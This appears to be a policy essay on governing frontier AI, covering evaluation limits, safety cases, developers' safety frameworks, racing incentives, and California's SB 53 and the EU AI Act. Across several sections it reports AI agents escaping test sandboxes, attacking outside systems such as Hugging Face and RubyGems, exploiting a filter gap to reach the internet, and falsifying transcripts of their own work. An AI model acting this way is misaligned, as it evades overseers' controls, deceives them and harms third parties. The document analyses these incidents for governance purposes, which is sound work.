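Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on virology questions, but that score doesn't show whether a beginner with such a model could do an expert's work. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a biology laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched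 off.

Participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

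This is reassuring, though less so than the headline figures suggest, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help.

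The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, since it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. But it tested beginners using mid-2025 models, and skilled users with late-2026 models might gain much more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Repeating such a trial for every release would be hard. By a standard formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% reliability would take about 350 people in each group. If each day of delay costs $50 million, as in the earlier illustration, waiting for eight weeks of laboratory work would cost society $2.8 billion. The paper appeared almost six months after the work ended, and by then frontier developers had released newer models.

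Conversely, a model can score well on tests and still have problems that appear in use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, governments that regulate AI quite differently increasingly agree that this "evaluation gap" exists.

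### Safety cases

A test score needs an argument to connect it to a conclusion about risk. Engineers in other dangerous industries write that argument down as a safety case, a practice that began in the nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can see which claim fails if a test turns out to be wrong.

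For AI, the argument usually takes one of two forms. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. A safeguards argument is that other measures will prevent the harm even if the model might be capable of it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists worked examples of both, including a 2024 template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 uses an inability argument for new weapons and a safeguards argument for known ones. An inability argument may no longer hold for the next model, while a safeguards argument can hold for longer but is subject to the statistical limit.

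A safety case can partly overcome that limit by combining evidence. Suppose two safeguards each let through at most 0.1% of attacks. If they fail independently, at most one attack in a million gets past both, so ten million attempts would lead to at most about ten failures, compared with up to 10,000 for one safeguard alone. But if the same disguised requests get past both, the second safeguard adds almost no protection. Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show whether they fail independently, so a developer who assumes this in a safety case has to state the assumption and defend it.

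Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. The report also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, including that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic's June legislative proposal (2026) would require developers to publish risk reports clear enough for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion.

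OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This would cover dangers that arise inside the laboratory before release. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A well-organised safety case can still be wrong, and a developer that writes its own has an interest in finding it convincing.

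### What weak tests mean for each side

Poor safety tests are a reason to distrust both a developer's assurance that its model is safe enough and an official's approval of it. Opponents of pre-approval can fairly say that an official cannot find a danger that the tests miss, and the earlier illustration showed that a review is much harder to justify if it misses most dangerous models. Official approval might even make matters worse if customers took it as proof of safety. But poor tests do not by themselves favour leaving the choice with the company.

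The two arrangements differ when test results are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. A strict licensing authority could have refused approval on the same results because the companies had not shown that their models were safe. But if the authority demanded proof that a safeguard would fail less than once in ten million attempts, it might never approve anything, so it would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as developers do now.

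One response is to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards, because real use supplies far more trials than any laboratory can. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.1% of attempts and monitors detect only one failure in ten. After 50,000 attempts, they would have detected about five failures, with a chance below 1% of having detected none. The developer could then repair the safeguard long before ten million attempts. Incidents can also change a developer's mind when planned tests have not. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after reviewing incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

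Monitoring already helps to correct excessive caution. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August, two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. This kind of mistake is fairly easy to notice because scientists complain when a model refuses to help them, whereas someone who has obtained help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues also caution that current post-release measures have limited effect and that repairs can disrupt businesses that depend on a model.

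The main objection to relying on monitoring is that some harms cannot be undone. In the example, about 50 failures would have occurred by the time monitors noticed five. Society could probably cope with 50 pieces of crude malware, but even one dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable. For such harms, a weak test before release is more useful than reliable detection afterwards, and an inconclusive result is a reason to limit who can use the model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5.1 by giving the public a version with stricter biology safeguards and reserving the more permissive version for people and organisations it had vetted.

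## Developers' own safety frameworks

At Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide how much doubt about a model's safety to accept, under a safety framework that the company wrote itself. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Several US states now require large developers to publish a framework but let the company decide most of its content.

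### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of the usual mechanism. It sets two thresholds for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-protected systems without human help.

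Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that counts as a warning sign. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by outside experts. If the group rates a model High, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, its rule is to "halt further development".

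The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. The first covers known biological and chemical weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to sabotage their developer's work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress.

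Anthropic used to attach a list of controls to each future level of capability. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer would have to argue convincingly. It publishes a risk report explaining its reasoning every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report and the plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the company also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

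Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, added one for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold for cyberattacks? | No | Yes | Yes |
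| What must staff produce? | A risk report every three to six months | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case |
| Who approves? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |

Companies can change these documents quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, a proposed change goes through the same process as a release decision, and the chief executive makes the final decision. So at both companies, the people who apply the rules also have a large part in rewriting them.

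### Anthropic's promise to pause

In early versions of its safety framework, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Readers can trace this promise through nine versions of the framework using Anthropic's public change log.

The October 2024 version kept that promise but loosened the testing requirements. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that models were far enough from each threshold, and it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one. That May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic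 gave technical reasons for these changes and also added new thresholds in the same period, so the policy did not simply get weaker.

The rewrite of February 2026 changed the promise itself. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. Its promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated-research threshold, and they depend on competitors:

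- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers the case where a close competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, which is when the pressure to rush would be greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than promising to pause.

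Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because, if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the old promise never firmly bound the board, which could delete it. But Anthropic wrote in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it under those conditions. Outsiders also lost a fairly clear standard for judging whether the company had broken its word.

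The conditions have since become harder to check. In July Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold again. Anthropic will not treat the second test as met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so Anthropic has to make a difficult judgement about the pace of the whole field before either applies.

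### The case for developer judgement

A developer knows its model before anyone else and can examine it in ways that outsiders usually cannot. For instance, after its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July, OpenAI began using detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. An official who sees only a model's answers would have less evidence for judging it. The developer can also notice problems as they arise during training, months before a model would normally reach a licensing office.

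Freedom to revise also has advantages, because a developer can correct its own framework much more easily than a legislature can correct a statute. In 2023 Anthropic treated an early ability to replicate and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this level of ability did not justify them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead.

The best example of developer judgement is the limited release of Mythos in April 2026, which gave selected partners time to repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. No law required this, and Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. An official enforcing that policy word for word would have had no obvious ground for stopping a general release. Executives who understood what the model could do acted on a danger that their rules had not anticipated. Two months later, Anthropic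 released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that were not ready in April.

This was a good decision, but it is better evidence of Anthropic's judgement in April 2026 than of developers' judgement in general. A less careful company would have been just as free to sell the model to anyone. Anthropic was also free to choose which organisations received help with their defences first, and its choice affected everyone who depended on software outside the programme.

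OpenAI's two pauses are the other main evidence that a company will slow down without being ordered to. The first followed a July incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to attack.

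On 7 August OpenAI also concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It had also begun closer monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. OpenAI took on these substantial burdens within weeks.

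The second pause followed the September incident in which an internal model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had given the model a search task and a stored copy of the web to use. On 20 September the model found a gap in the filter for domain-name requests, which turn a web address into a network location, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a research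 model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

A licensing authority that examined finished models would probably have played no part in either episode. OpenAI noticed the problem in September, stopped work and changed its methods in less time than the 30-day review in the earlier illustration would take.

### What the companies missed

The same incidents are also evidence of poor judgement. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer's main advantage is supposed to be its knowledge of the model, but OpenAI decided how closely to monitor this one based on a mistaken estimate of its capabilities.

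The September incident tested a procedure OpenAI had introduced in August, under which staff who receive an alert should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The November system addresses this failure, but its 35-second shutdown time starts when the order to stop is given, so a person or an automated system still has to give that order promptly.

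OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. It is hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt development. It stopped many Astra workloads but continued those that met its new security requirements. Continuing was allowed if those requirements count as the Critical standard that the framework called for, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

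In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 9 September, it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no evidence that the models tried to conceal their actions in the four cases, but judged the behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

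A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune described one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

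None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, and the public knows about most of them because the companies published what they found. But a disclosure two months late would be useless in an emergency. Still, requiring government approval before public release would have prevented few of these incidents, because they happened during testing and internal use.

Some employees have concluded that the companies cannot be trusted with these decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported his resignation in its newsletter, along with the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models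 low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the size of the danger than about whether Anthropic is handling it responsibly.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Two departures are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees, though Robinson's job gave him an unusually close view of how OpenAI turned test results into public assurances.

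Outsiders cannot easily check even basic facts about how a company staffs its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Scoring the promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

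A company that scored zero here published no evidence of keeping the commitment, though it may still have kept it. Some companies may have said little about their defences to avoid helping thieves. But when a company publishes nothing about how it keeps a public promise, outsiders cannot rely on that promise.

Later ratings are not much higher. In its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. None of the seven companies in the index received better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute, whose president is Tegmark, favours strict regulation, and its reviewers graded companies partly on what they thought the companies should do. The index is therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than the study by Wang and colleagues.

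Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. The missing techniques matter more than the delay because they could have made a model look less capable than it was, though Anthropic thought the risk was low. The company dealt with the late tests partly by allowing itself six months between rounds instead of three.

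### Why a careful company might still rush

In a hypothetical example, two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion. If both are careful, or both rush, each has an equal chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. A firm that wins by rushing has a 30% chance of causing an accident that destroys the market for everyone. The table gives the expected payoffs in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

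| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **A rushes** | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

Firms A and B each earn more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and expect $35 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions may not be enough to escape it, because a firm that stays careful alone expects to earn nothing.

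The outcome depends on how likely an accident is. If the chance rises to 60%, a firm that rushes alone expects only $40 billion, so being careful is the better choice as long as the rival is careful too. Conditional promises like Anthropic's can then work, because each firm mainly needs assurance that the other will be careful. At 30%, that assurance is not enough, because a firm that knows its rival will be careful expects $20 billion more from rushing.

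This can change if both firms have promised to be careful and face a penalty for breaking that promise. If the penalty is more than $20 billion, neither firm gains by breaking the promise first. If it is more than $35 billion, each firm does better by being careful even if the other rushes.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of many developers who tend to copy whatever has worked for others. A developer that skips precautions works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster. When the prize is large, developers as a group do better by being careful if

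p > 1 − 1/s

but competition leads them to be careful only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, developers skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking them. Below 33%, skipping precautions is better for the group, so a regulator who punishes everyone who does so slows useful work for no gain.

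Han and his co-authors then let developers choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely, and punished only those who signed and broke it. This produced good outcomes in every short-race scenario they examined, whether the other developers or an institution imposed the punishment. The result often encourages people who prefer voluntary commitments, but it depends on the punishment, and today's frameworks contain no comparable penalty. Unless a disclosure law applies, a company that breaks its own policy may face only bad publicity or the loss of employees.

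The model also measures success by what happens to the developers. If a disaster kills people who had no part in the race, careful work is worth far more to society than the formula implies. The difference between a developer's losses and society's may help explain OpenAI's behaviour in 2026. The July incident damaged its research systems and endangered its work, so the company had commercial as well as ethical reasons to pause. A company would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a biological attack, so its private reasons for delay would be weaker.

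Events in August somewhat resembled the table, in that OpenAI paused part of its training and Anthropic saw no need to do the same. But the simple model does not predict OpenAI's pause, and the leading companies also signed a joint letter on pacing frontier development. Some of them doubt that this will be enough. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged whether developers' safety arguments were adequate, and states on its policy page that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe". OpenAI wants governments to change companies' incentives alongside any collective action the companies take.

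### The chemical industry's experiment

The chemical industry provides the classic test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Partly to recover public trust, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt its principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but the association set no explicit penalties for members that failed to follow them.

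Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that factories reported to the federal government, adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that some firms had joined for the reputation and left the effort to others.

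The comparison cannot prove that membership caused the slower improvement, because the firms that joined were already different. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and found that members' plants had about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants.

Voluntary promises could work better in frontier AI than they did in the chemical industry. There are only a handful of leading developers, and they watch one another closely, so it is harder for one to do less than the rest without being noticed. But the chemical industry's programme was easier to evaluate. Federal law required factories to report their emissions whether or not their owners had joined, so researchers could tell that the programme was failing. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose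 to publish.

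## Disclosure laws and rules that can be revised

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer still decides what its framework contains and whether a model is safe enough to release.

California settled on this middle course after a stricter attempt failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the bill would have required developers to carry out safety testing, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down promptly. A working group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a gentler approach, "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed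 that approach.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles Collingridge's. SB 53 is meant to ease it by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. A fair test of the law's first year is therefore how much the state learned.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

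| Duty of a large developer | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it | The public |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
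| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a flexible structure that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The law sets no minimum for any of the ten. A company that rarely hires outside assessors could apparently comply by describing that practice accurately.

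Once a large developer has published its framework, though, breaking it is illegal. It is also illegal to fail to publish or report what the law requires, or to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2% of one year's revenue. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

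SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections could matter a good deal because a state that does not inspect laboratories depends on people inside them to notice when a developer breaks its promises. According to the committee analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

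New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design as California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main differences. The New York and Illinois laws give developers 72 hours to report an incident, allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and require large developers to keep information about their ownership and business on file with a state agency. New York also lets officials write detailed rules under the statute, and Illinois requires audits. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers and Morrison Foerster, so only California's has any record to examine.

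### The first year in California

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first serious test of the reporting duty. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) took part in the escape from the test environment, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own work.

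California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The statute recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
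- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face. The falsified transcripts look most like the fourth kind, but someone first has to decide that they show materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that a developer cannot make that judgement with confidence. It is also unclear whether the model mainly responsible exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If it did not, the law does not count it as a frontier model.

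The law therefore failed to collect the early warnings that a government under deep uncertainty needs most. This was partly deliberate, since legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm, according to the California Assembly analysis. Wiener now thinks passing the narrower law was a mistake. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies the agents attacked and the developers themselves. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

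The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first yearly summary of incidents on 1 January 2027. The summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, and the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers reported during 2026, or whether any report came late.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. It published the new text and explained the change, much as SB 53 requires. The law binds a developer to its framework only until the developer changes it, and the developer may weaken it as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. California therefore had no ground in SB 53 to object.

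Holding companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that finished a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, could now face a penalty if its framework named a deadline. A rival that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" would be hard to penalize for the same delay. Without a minimum standard, a vague framework carries the least legal risk. In November, more than ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues still listed how detailed frameworks should be among California's open choices.

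The "verify" half of the approach is weaker than the "trust" half. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The confidential summaries of internal risks do not fill this gap, because they cover only the assessments a developer chose to carry out, so a developer that tests less has less to report.

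The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment, but expects the law's value to depend on how well the state carries it out. Both arguments reasonably allow for an incomplete first version, but they depend on the state noticing what is missing and fixing it quickly.

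California has started to consider changes to SB 53. On 18 September, about two months after the attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting and study compulsory independent verification by 16 November. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events whether or not anyone is hurt, such as a model getting around its controls, attacking a computer system on its own or having its unreleased weights stolen. This would be easier to enforce than the present test because nobody would have to estimate a catastrophic risk first. GovAI also proposes reporting near misses and independently investigating the worst cases. But the public knew about the incident that prompted Newsom's order because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, not because SB 53 required it to.

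### Europe's stronger regulator

The European Union's AI Act also relies on developers to manage their own risks, but it gives officials more power to intervene. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

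The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in 2025, spells out these broad duties in detail. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, before placing the model on the market. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies may refuse to sign and show compliance another way. Herbosch reports that signatories can count on "increased trust" from the Commission, which will focus on whether they follow the Code.

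The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a form of blocking power that the Commission can use for cause against a model on the market, but it cannot make every developer wait for its approval before release.

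So far the Commission has used these powers gently. OpenAI told the Commission about the attack on Hugging Face but did not file a report on an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that no report was filed and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

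It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the Code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. The Act may also not apply to a model that a company has never placed on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, although a model that it did release in July was also involved.

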